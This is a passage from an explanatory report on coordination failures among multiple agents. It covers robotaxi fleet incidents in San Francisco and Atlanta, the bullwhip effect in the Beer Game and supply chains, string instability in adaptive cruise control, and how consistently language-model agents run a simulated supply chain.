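The agents did not share an objective either. The researchers told each one to maximise its own score, and an agent that takes the last place leaves the others without one. Rational players would also crowd the resource under this scoring. With four players and room for two, in the one equilibrium where all four go with the same probability, each goes about 65% of the time and they overload the resource in 57% of rounds. The small models' rate of 53.8% is close to that, so self-interest could account for it, and the failure is closer to conflict than to miscoordination.

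Self-interest does not explain the large models' 72.5% overload rate as easily, but that figure is doubtful. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs varied personality, model size and the method of adding randomness all at once, so model size may not explain the difference. The figure also seems to conflict with another of their results. With four players and room for two, an overload involves at least three agents, so at a rate of 72.5% the average agent must take part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds. But the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-player, large-model runs in a group whose members did so in only 21% of rounds on average. The two results may come from different runs.

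To test for crowding among agents with a common goal, researchers would score every agent on the group's total and compare copies of one model with a mixture of models. Until someone runs this test, robotaxi fleets are better evidence, because each fleet has one owner and one set of software.

### The San Francisco power cut

Applying the substitution test to a fleet means asking whether a single car would have had the same trouble if every vehicle around it had had a human driver. If so, each car has the same fault; otherwise, the trouble comes from the cars' effects on one another.

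On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can cross safely and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that its cars had no notable trouble with dark lights in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

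Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car couldn't proceed without outside help. SFCTA reports that more than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that people had to retrieve the car in at least 63. Waymo says the total may include cars held up by ordinary congestion or another stationary vehicle, so it may overstate the number of stops at dark traffic lights.

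A help line can become overloaded quite suddenly. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes a minute. If 800 cars each ask for help after every 20 minutes of driving, about 38 assistants are busy at any time and the cars hardly wait. If each car asks after every five minutes instead, the 70 assistants can keep only 350 cars moving. The other 450 are stopped at any given time, and each request stops a car for over six minutes.

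Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for such failures. In the illustration, keeping the wait short would take about 133 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

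This is the clearest case of crowding among the fleet incidents. A lone Waymo among human drivers would presumably have got a prompt answer, as the cars did earlier that afternoon. Each request placed little burden on the car that made it, but it used assistants' time that other cars needed. Darkness after sunset, at about 5 p.m., may also have made each car less certain, but that would explain only the extra requests, not the slow answers.

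The cars also shared the fault of being more cautious than they needed to be. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. The company wrote there that it had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment. The requests suited a small fleet but stayed in place as the fleet grew, and Waymo said it was now adapting them to its current scale.

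Waymo's hotline for first responders was also overloaded. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and that one caller stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its route. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved several cars. The agency cautions that the effects of the stranded cars and the power cut are hard to separate in its records.

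The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, has not settled what caused the stops either. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which was still a proposal in September, deals with permits, exemptions and airports.

### A cul-de-sac in Atlanta

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, complained that empty Waymo cars kept driving in, turning round and leaving. One neighbour told WSB-TV that 50 had come through between six and seven in the morning. Waymo said its cars wait in busy areas so they can respond quickly to demand, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*. *Waymo driverless cars overrun Atlanta neighborhood* (Stimson, 2026) attributes the visits to an apparent routing problem.

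The empty cars were a nuisance because there were so many of them; one an hour would hardly have bothered anyone. Waymo's explanation leaves open whether the cars failed to coordinate. If each car chose the street for itself from the same map of demand, they did, and the result was crowding. If Waymo's central dispatch software chose the street for all of them, a single program made the same bad decision 50 times, and the cars had no decisions to coordinate.

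The street also jammed at least once. According to ClubAlfa, a resident put up a sign warning that children were about, some cars had difficulty turning round, and as many as eight got stuck. If a car could not have turned there even on its own, the fault was in that car. But each stuck car also took up space the others needed, so eight cars could block a street where one alone would eventually have turned round.

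### San Francisco on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the event. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of cars stranded in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, and says some ran out of power. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) says about a dozen were affected. The counts may cover different places or different degrees of trouble.

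The jam had causes besides Waymo. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, lists a bigger crowd than expected and the volume of private cars, and SlashGear adds unexpected road closures. Barmann also reports that Uber blamed Waymo for several obstructions in a letter, though Uber competes with Waymo for passengers in the city.

A single Waymo with a low battery would also have run out of power in traffic that stood still for hours, so the fault lay in how the company prepared each car. Having the same fault across the fleet made the problem worse, because each car that stopped in a lane made those behind it wait longer and drained their batteries further. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that tow trucks then got caught in the same traffic and that some removals took three to four hours.

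The number of Waymos in one place looks more like crowding. A busy event is a sensible place for one empty robotaxi to look for a passenger, but dozens of them fill the space where passengers would get in. To confirm this, Waymo would have to show how many of the cars were empty and why they went there.

Sam Gebler, president of the city's firefighters' union, described another way one stop can spread. When Waymos travel in a long line, he told KQED, "if the first one doesn't know what to do, the rest turn into paperweights". A car that waits behind any stopped vehicle would also wait behind a human driver, so the fault is in each car. But a line of human drivers would usually include somebody willing to turn round or drive past, whereas cars with the same policy either all find the way out or all stay stuck.

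Waymo's spokesperson answered the mayor's criticism by citing other big events that the fleet had served successfully, including World Cup matches. Those successes show that the cars can handle some large crowds, but they are weak evidence about crowding among the cars without the number of cars at each event. The mayor has asked the state to make companies prove in tests that their vehicles can handle such events. A test with only a few cars could miss the crowding problem, as the uneventful first hours of the power cut suggest.

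*Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes state rules that, since April 2026, have let local officials restrict driverless cars' access to certain areas in an emergency. These restrictions limit how many cars can gather in a danger zone, whatever their reason for going there. But restricting only the fireworks area could send every car to the same street just outside it.

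### The advantages of identical software

A city of human drivers would not have sent hundreds of requests to one help line, but nobody could have retrained them all within weeks. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a fleet-wide software update three days after the power cut. By the end of January, Waymo could mark a region as blacked out so that cars there would ask for help less often, and it had added an alarm for surges in requests.

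Identical software also makes a fleet easier to predict. The designer knows the rule every car will follow, and can simulate how 800 copies would behave in a power cut before one happens. On the evening of the power cut, Waymo used its control over the whole fleet to bring the cars back to their depots in waves, so that they would not crowd together again.

A tie-breaking rule like those for the narrow street can also divide a whole fleet. In the side-street example, every car could run the rule "take the side street if your fleet number ends in 0 to 5". If the 100 cars have consecutive numbers, exactly 60 take it every time. Total demand then has no variance, which corresponds to a correlation of -1/99 in the formula. This is better than having each car choose the side street independently with a probability of 0.6, which would send more than 60 cars down it in nearly half of all rounds.

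An update can correct only a fault that somebody has noticed, and the correction may not be complete. Waymo's changes after the power cut dealt with dark traffic lights, so they were little use on the Fourth of July. SlashGear reports that the company also paused freeway rides nationwide in 2026 while it updated the software for construction zones. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Because every car runs the same software, a regulator that suspects a fault in it has reason to stop the whole fleet.

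## Why do small changes grow as they pass along a chain of agents?

Agents in a supply chain or a line of traffic react mainly to their neighbours, unlike robotaxis that crowd into the same street. If each agent reacts slightly more strongly than the one before it, a small change at one end of the chain becomes a large one at the other.

### The Beer Game

The best-known demonstration is the Beer Game, a teaching exercise from MIT that researchers now also use to test language models. Four players each run one stage of a supply chain, either the retailer, the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory. Customers buy from the retailer, which orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews the beer. Each week, the players decide only how much to order or brew.

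*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) sets out the rules for an experiment that Sterman published in its final form in 1989. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case of backlog (beer that a customer has ordered but not received) costs $1. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer arrives three weeks after the player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk to one another. Each player starts with 12 cases. Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week from then on.

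Suppose the retailer wants to keep 12 cases of beer in stock. Each week it orders what it has just sold plus any shortfall in stock, but it forgets to count the beer already on its way. The table compares it with a careful retailer that subtracts beer on order and allows for the higher sales while it waits. Deliveries take exactly three weeks, and the wholesaler never runs out.

| Week | Forgetful retailer's stock | Its order | Careful retailer's stock | Its order |
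|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

In weeks 5 to 7, both retailers receive 4 cases a week and sell 8, so each ends up 12 cases short. The careful retailer orders those 12 cases once. The forgetful one keeps reordering them until the first large delivery arrives, which leaves it with 20 cases too many. It then orders nothing for several weeks, although customers are still buying 8 cases a week.

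When customers want 4 more cases and all four players are forgetful, each player's first reaction doubles the increase. The retailer orders 12 cases in week 5, the wholesaler 20 in week 6 and the distributor 36 in week 7. In week 8 the factory starts to brew 68 cases.

### Sterman's players

Sterman analysed 11 games played by 44 MIT students and business executives. Each player bet $1, and the team with the lowest total cost won all the money, so team-mates had the same objective. On average, the factory's orders peaked at 32 cases a week. Their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailer's orders. Backlogs peaked at an average of 35 cases, and stocks peaked a few weeks later at an average of 40.

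To find out how the players made their decisions, Sterman fitted a rule to each one's orders:

order = *F* + α(*S* - stock - β × beer on order)

*F* is the number of cases the player expects its customer to order, and *S* is a target that covers both stock and beer on order. The player corrects a fraction α of any shortfall each week. β is the fraction of the beer on order that the player takes into account, from 0 for the forgetful retailer to 1 for the careful one. On average, the rule explained 71% of the variance in a player's orders. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took account of more than two thirds of the beer on order.

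The Grizzly team's factory ignored the beer it had already ordered (β = 0). When its distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, it raised its own from 4 to 50, and it later had 69 cases in stock. The Suds team's factory fully counted the beer it had on order. Its distributor's orders peaked at 50 cases, but its own orders rose by less than the distributor's. By the substitution test, the Grizzly factory's mistake was largely an individual error, since it would have ordered too much for any customer whose demand rose. The Suds factory shows that one steady agent can reduce a swing that others have created.

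The players' total costs averaged ten times Sterman's benchmark, but this ratio exaggerates how badly they played. He found the benchmark by testing different settings of the same rule on the actual pattern of demand and keeping the cheapest. Those settings count all the beer on order and never update the forecast. With them, after a one-off adjustment at the factory, every player orders exactly what its customer has just ordered. In the example above, the retailer would order 8 cases from week 5 onwards. Its stock would fall to 0 in week 7 and stay there, with no backlog, and orders to the factory would rise from 4 to 8 and no further. This plan is excellent if demand changes only once, but the players could not have known that it would. The low values of β are stronger evidence of poor play because they do not depend on the benchmark.

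After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell, and they blamed their results on the customers. A factory that sees only its distributor's orders cannot easily tell a real change in demand from the reactions of the players in between.

### Causes that need no mistakes

The careful retailer in the table made no mistake, yet it ordered 20 cases after demand rose by only 4. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) argues that rational firms like this one can cause the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more as they pass along a supply chain from the customer to the factory. Procter & Gamble had noticed the effect in orders for nappies, which varied far more than consumer demand could explain.

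Lee and colleagues start with a retailer whose orders vary exactly as much as its sales. The retailer doesn't use past sales to predict future ones, its supplier never runs short, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price never changes. Its best policy is to keep the total of its stock and goods on order constant, so it reorders what it has sold. Removing each condition introduces a different cause of the bullwhip effect: forecasting, rationing, batching, or price changes.

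**Forecasting** makes a retailer order more than it sold after a good week. The retailer replaces what it sold and also raises its stock target because it now expects to sell more. Suppose that, on average, half of any rise or fall in demand carries over to the next week. Under the formula of Lee and colleagues, the variance of orders is then 2.64 times the variance of sales with a two-week delivery delay, and 1.75 times with no delay. This happens even though the retailer knows exactly how demand behaves and makes the best possible forecast.

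**Batching** occurs because a lorry costs about as much half empty as full, so shops save up their orders. Suppose 20 shops each sell an average of 10 crates a day, with a standard deviation of 2, and each orders every fifth day. The warehouse receives orders for an average of 200 crates a day, but the daily variation depends on which days the shops order.

| When the shops order | Standard deviation of daily orders |
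|---|---|
| Four shops each day | 9 crates |
| Each shop on a random day | 90 crates |
| All 20 on the same day | 400 crates |

The variation in the first row matches the variation in sales, so a good timetable removes the problem. But many timetables are equally good, and shops with the same software may all choose to order on Monday. Lee and colleagues consider synchronised ordering common, and mention manufacturers that receive over 70% of a month's orders in its last week.

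**Rationing** leads buyers to inflate their orders. Suppose two shops each need 60 crates, but the factory has only 100 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both shops order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 90 instead, it gets the 60 it needs and the other gets 40. If both order 90, each gets 50 again, and the factory receives orders for 180 crates when customers want only 120.

**Price changes** encourage buyers to stock up when a product is cheap and then order little until the next discount.

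Forecasting and batching can still amplify changes in orders when everyone minimises the chain's total cost, because a retailer still has to prepare for higher demand and a half-empty lorry still wastes the chain's money. But shops no longer have a reason to exaggerate their orders during a shortage, since taking beer from another shop with the same need doesn't help the chain. Nor is there a reason to stock up when one stage offers another a discount, because the buyer's saving is the seller's loss. Stocking up still makes sense if the price of something from outside the chain, such as hops, is temporarily low. Rationing and price changes within the chain therefore cause a bullwhip effect only when agents have competing interests, as separate firms often do.

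Lee and colleagues suggest that players in the Beer Game may also have been reacting sensibly to limited information, though the researchers agree from their own experience that players forget beer they have already ordered. Both explanations can be true. A player who has never seen the demand pattern has good reason to raise their forecast after receiving a large order, but no forecast justifies ordering the same undelivered cases again.

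### How much forecasting adds

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, calculate how much a simple forecast adds to the variability of orders. In their model, a retailer predicts weekly demand by averaging demand over the last *p* weeks. It then orders enough to bring its stock and goods on order to a total of *L* times that average, plus any safety stock. An order placed at the end of one week arrives at the start of the week *L* weeks later. Simchi-Levi, in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, specifies that *L* is the lead time plus one, so when *L* is 2, one full week passes between order and delivery.

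Each new week changes the average by the difference between the newest week's demand and that of the week that drops out, divided by *p*. The target changes by *L* times as much. Without safety stock, the retailer's order is therefore

order = (1 + *L*/*p*) × newest week's demand - (*L*/*p*) × dropped week's demand

If demand in one week is independent of demand in another, the variance of the order is the variance of demand multiplied by the sum of the two squared coefficients:

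order variance / demand variance = (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the ratio is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12. This is a lower bound for a retailer that also keeps safety stock based on its recent forecast errors, because that stock adds variation. The proof assumes that random changes in demand are symmetrical around the average and that the retailer can return surplus stock for free. Few suppliers allow free returns, but Chen and colleagues report that dropping that assumption made little difference in simulations.

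In a chain of four such stages, the growth in order variance depends on the information each stage has. The table gives the order variance at each stage as a multiple of the variance of customer demand.

| Stage | Sees only the orders it receives (at least) | Sees customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Distributor | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 9.3 |

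Suppose customers buy 10 cases more than usual in one week. Their five-week average rises by 2, so the retailer raises its target by 4 and orders 14 more than usual. If the wholesaler sees only that order, it treats all 14 cases as new demand and orders 19.6 more. The distributor orders about 27 more, and the factory brews about 38 more. If every stage instead sees what customers bought, each one passes on the order it receives and adds 4 cases for its own target. The increases are then 14, 18, 22 and 26.

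Sharing demand data keeps each stage from amplifying swings that other stages have already exaggerated. Swings still grow, though, because every stage has its own delivery delay to cover and adjusts its target whenever the forecast changes. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* reaches the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues add that stages with the same data but different forecasting methods will still cause extra swings.

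Sharing may help even more than the table suggests, because the figure of 20.2 is a minimum. It is a minimum because the retailer's orders aren't independent. A week of high demand causes a large order at once and a small one five weeks later, and the later stages amplify that pattern too. An exact calculation for a chain with no safety stock gives about 38.

The stages could also reduce the growth by averaging over more weeks. With a 20-week average (*p* = 20), the ratio for one stage falls to 1.22. But after a permanent rise in demand, that average takes 20 weeks to catch up, and the shops may run out in the meantime. In the model, demand never changes permanently, so the retailer would do best not to update its forecast at all. A real retailer can't rule out a permanent change, and updating its forecast to prepare for one adds some variation to its orders.

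The swings from forecasting are a better example of miscoordination than the Grizzly factory's overordering, because the trouble comes from putting several stages in a row. Each stage accounts for the goods it has ordered but not yet received, and would cope well with a customer whose orders were steady. Lee and colleagues cite trade estimates from 1993 that distorted orders add 12.5 to 25% to costs through effects such as overtime and spare capacity.

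### Braking in a line of cars

Cars in a line can amplify changes in speed in much the same way. Adaptive cruise control uses sensors to follow the car ahead at a chosen distance. If the leader slows down, the follower keeps its old speed for a moment while its software processes the measurements, and the gap shrinks. To restore the gap, the follower has to drive more slowly than the leader for a while. The next car then reacts to a bigger slowdown than the first follower did.

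The gain is the size of a car's speed change divided by that of the car ahead. With a gain of 0.9, a disturbance shrinks to about a third of its original size after ten cars. With a gain of 1.1, it grows to 2.6 times that size, so a slowdown of 5 km/h becomes one of 13 km/h. A line of cars in which disturbances grow this way is called string unstable. The gain depends on how quickly the speed of the car ahead varies, so the same line can amplify slow waves and damp quick ones.

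Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. They drove each one behind a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule, and fitted this equation to the results:

acceleration = *k*₁(*s* - η - *Tv*) + *k*₂(*u* - *v*)

Here *s* is the gap to the car ahead, η is the gap the car would keep at a standstill, *T* is the car's chosen time gap, *v* is its speed and *u* is the speed of the car ahead. The measurements of *s* and *u* are up to a second old. The constant *k*₁ sets how strongly the car corrects its distance, much as α in Sterman's rule sets how strongly a player corrects its stock. The constant *k*₂ sets how strongly the car corrects its speed.

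Without measurement delay, the gain would never exceed 1 as long as *k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* was at least 2. For one of the sedans at its closest setting, this sum is only 0.59. To reach 2 with the same *k*₁ and *k*₂, the sedan would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.8, and the measurement delay makes the necessary gap even longer. Following more closely fits more cars onto the road but makes the line less stable.

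All seven models were string unstable at both their closest and their widest settings. For six of them, this conclusion is based only on the fitted equations. The researchers also tested the seventh, the sedan, on the road, with seven identical cars following a lead vehicle. When the leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, each follower braked harder than the one in front. The last car fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, and handed control back to its driver. A disturbance of 6 mph grew to 25 mph over seven cars, an average gain of about 1.23 per car. The sedan's fitted equation predicted less growth, so the equations for the other models may also underestimate their instability.

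Some disturbances can shrink even in a string-unstable chain. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* that a 2015 electric car was string unstable, yet a moderately long line of them damped some disturbances in simulations.

Human drivers are string unstable too. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews road experiments that confirm this, and reports contradictory results on whether cruise control is more stable. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), another review, repeats the finding that commercial systems were unstable but might still do better than people. The 2018 tests did not directly compare cruise control with human drivers, so they do not show that it makes traffic worse. They are also weak evidence about today's robotaxis, because they covered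 driver-assistance systems that are now eight years old.

Engineers can design more stable controllers, at least in simulation. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) tested one on a standard schedule of aggressive driving. Disturbances grew along the line of cars at a time gap of 0.2 seconds, but not at gaps longer than 0.4 seconds. They grew sharply with a more conventional controller.

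A disturbance can die out even if some cars amplify it. If nine cars each have a gain of 1.1 and the tenth has a gain of 0.4, the disturbance ends up slightly smaller than it began. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues mention an experiment in which one autonomous car eliminated stop-and-go waves among the vehicles on a circular track. The Suds factory similarly damped disturbances in its supply chain.

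### Differences between orders and speeds

The gap between two cars grows or shrinks with the difference between their speeds, as a shop's stock does with the difference between deliveries and sales. But a car has much less freedom to let the gap absorb a disturbance, because it crashes if the gap reaches zero, whereas a shop that runs out of stock can record a backlog and deliver later.

The growth figures for cars and supply chains also measure different things. The gain used for cars compares the sizes of two swings, while the bullwhip ratio used for supply chains compares their variances, which scale with the square of swing size. A bullwhip ratio of 2.12 therefore corresponds to a gain of about 1.46, and the sedan's gain of 1.23 corresponds to a bullwhip ratio of about 1.5.

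Small changes grow for only some of the same reasons in traffic and in supply chains. Both involve delays and overcorrection, but cars have no equivalent of bulk discounts, full lorries, exaggerated orders, or orders that may be forgotten during the weeks before they arrive. A car's delays last about a second, and it can detect the car ahead the whole time, whereas the factory player in the Beer Game learns about a change in customer demand only through three other players' orders.

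In traffic, a disturbance travels mainly backward, since a car that brakes rarely affects the car in front. In a supply chain, orders travel up and shortages travel back down. If the wholesaler runs out, the retailer's deliveries arrive late, and a retailer that doesn't know why may order even more. Multiplying together a fixed gain for each stage therefore approximates the growth reasonably well in a line of cars, but it can be far off in a supply chain where some stages have run out of stock.

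## How well do language-model agents run a supply chain together?

Language models can now play all four roles in the Beer Game, and the best have much lower costs than most student teams. But the same model, given the same instructions and the same customer demand, can place very different orders from one game to the next. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) measured both the costs and the inconsistency in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*.

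The researchers gave each of the four stages its own copy of one model. Every week, each copy received a short written summary of its stock, its backlog, its customer's latest order and its own last order and delivery, and replied with how many cases to order. For comparison, the researchers used games that more than 100 Georgia Tech students, in 12 cohorts, had played under the same conditions. They cite earlier experiments in which students and supply-chain managers got similar results.

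### Costs compared with students

The table gives average total costs in dollars for a 20-week game. In the last column, the agents also received current customer demand and had a spending limit.

| Players | Without help | With demand data and a spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 | |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | |
| Students | 3,207 | |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,063 |
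| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 652 |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and moving from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 cut them by 82%. The best results came from Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, although the paper's appendix labels the same results Qwen2.5 3B. Its costs were already 77% below the students' average when it had no help, and 80% below with both kinds of help.

The students' average makes the models look better than they would against a typical team. The researchers left out one cohort that spent $208,920, but the remaining 11 teams' totals still ranged from $696 to $8,785, with a median of $1,735. GPT-5 mini's average is a third below the students' average, but seven of the 11 teams spent less than it did. Qwen's lead is more convincing, because only one team spent less than its unaided average of $728.

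*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), an article for managers by the same team, reports that the newer models often used an order-up-to rule, as the careful retailer did. Under this rule, each order brings the total of stock and goods already on order up to a target. The older models often gave no coherent reason for their orders. Two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, failed to give their decision in the required format more than a quarter of the time, which is an individual error.

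A short program can follow an order-up-to rule exactly, and would have been a harder benchmark than the students were. Long and colleagues argue that fixed rules cannot learn or reason about trade-offs as language models can. Those abilities may matter in a real company, but a game in which demand changes only once hardly tests them.

### The same game, different orders

To measure consistency, Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times with each of three models. Customers bought the same amounts in every run. The last column gives the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average.

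| Model, without help | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

The paper reports variation of 26 to 45% in its text, but up to 52% in its table. GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average. A company that got a good result from one trial of this model would still know little about what the next attempt would cost.

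The student teams varied even more, with a coefficient of variation of about 90% across the six teams that the researchers kept for the 25-week game. But each team had different people, while all 30 games with GPT-5 mini used the same model and instructions.

A model with low variation can also play badly. In the 20-week game, GPT-4o mini had the lowest coefficient of variation of any model, at 13%, but its costs were more than twice the students'.

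### Agent bullwhip

The classical bullwhip effect concerns how much orders vary from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for a different kind of growth, in how much the order for a given week varies between repeated games with the same demand. For two neighbouring stages, they calculate the ratio

Ψ = variance of the supplier's order across games / variance of its customer's order across games

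where both orders are from the same week. Suppose that in week 15 of four games, the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases, and the wholesaler orders 5, 8, 8 and 11. The variances are 0.5 and 4.5, so Ψ is 9. Any value above 1 means that inconsistency is growing up the chain. A second ratio compares one stage's variance in a given week with its variance the week before, to show whether inconsistency grows over time.

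A supply chain can have a severe classical bullwhip without an agent bullwhip. For example, the forgetful retailer described earlier would place the same excessive orders in every game.

Both kinds of agent bullwhip appeared in the 30 games with Qwen-3 4B. The retailer's orders varied little between games, the wholesaler's more, and the distributor's and factory's most. The variation at each stage also tended to grow over the weeks. If the distributor orders slightly more in one game than in another, it later has more stock, which changes its next order and the orders of everyone it deals with.

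### Variation from customers and from agents

In a real supply chain, customer demand also differs from one year to the next, so a company needs to know how much of the variation in orders comes from its customers and how much from its agents. Long and colleagues separate the two with a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance:

total variance = variance of the average order under each demand pattern + average variance of orders within each pattern

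Suppose demand is equally likely to be calm or rising. When demand is calm, the factory orders 4 or 8 cases, equally often. When it is rising, the factory orders 10 or 18, also equally often. The average order is 6 cases in calm conditions and 14 in rising ones, and the variance between these averages, 16, is due to customers. The variance within each condition is 4 when demand is calm and 16 when it is rising, and the average of these, 10, is due to the agents. The total variance is therefore 26, and steadier demand could reduce it only to 10.

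The researchers also ran games in which customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. Orders still varied between games, and the variation was greater further up the chain and later in the game. Since demand was constant, the agents must have created all of this variation.

A simplified model in the paper shows how small inconsistencies could build up. Each agent forecasts its customer's orders by moving its forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the latest order. It then aims for a stock of θ times the forecast, plus a random error with variance σ². If an agent aims one case too high this week, it orders one case too many, and next week it orders one too few to get back to its usual target. Each error affects two orders, so the retailer's orders have a variance of 2σ² even when demand is constant.

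The next stage adds errors of its own and amplifies those it receives. On average, each stage multiplies the variance of incoming orders by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 - λ)

The table applies this to a chain with a θ of 3, a demand variance of 1 and a σ² of 1. All figures are minimums.

| Stage | From customers, λ = 0.2 | From agents, λ = 0.2 | From customers, λ = 0.02 | From agents, λ = 0.02 |
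|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Wholesaler | 6.8 | 7.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Distributor | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| Factory | 45.7 | 55.9 | 1.6 | 9.6 |

With very steady forecasts (λ = 0.02), the chain barely amplifies changes in demand, but the agents' errors still accumulate because every stage adds new ones. The usual remedies for the bullwhip effect, such as smoother forecasts, would therefore remove only some of the inconsistency. Long and colleagues do not claim that language models follow this formula, and the formula allows negative orders, which the game does not.

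### Why majority votes did not help

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this for every order, first with 10 answers and then with 100. Orders still varied widely between games, and taking the median answer instead gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy, so it repeats the same mistakes when sampled more often, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring beer on order.

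That cannot be the full explanation, because a bad policy can still be consistent. If one answer had clearly won every vote, all the games would have followed the same path, however expensive, so many of the votes must have been close. Suppose a factory has a backlog, and the model's answer is 0 half the time, because it counts the beer on its way, and 40 the other half, because it leaves that beer out. Even with 100 votes, the winning answer depends on chance, and the median is just as unpredictable.

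The researchers' mathematical model does not predict the failure either. In that model, variation in orders is proportional to variation in the agents' errors. If the answers followed a bell curve, the median of 100 would have about an eighth of the standard deviation of a single answer, so the orders would vary much less. The real agents probably either switch between very different answers or react so strongly that tiny differences soon become large. In both cases, the researchers' main recommendation to change the policy rather than average its answers still makes sense.

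### Spending limits and extra information

A spending limit prevents the most extreme orders but doesn't make the agent better at judging what it needs. In the 20-week game, the limit cut average costs by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 39% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for GPT-5 mini and 3% for Qwen. In the 25-week game, Long and colleagues set the limit at twice total customer demand. Qwen's average cost fell by 22%, its highest cost fell by 45%, and its coefficient of variation fell from 26% to 12%.

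The researchers set the limit knowing that customers would buy 184 cases over those 25 weeks. A company would have to guess how much its customers would buy. If it guessed too high, the limit would seldom stop a bad order, and if demand unexpectedly tripled, the limit could leave the shops empty. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the limit is difficult when demand is uncertain.

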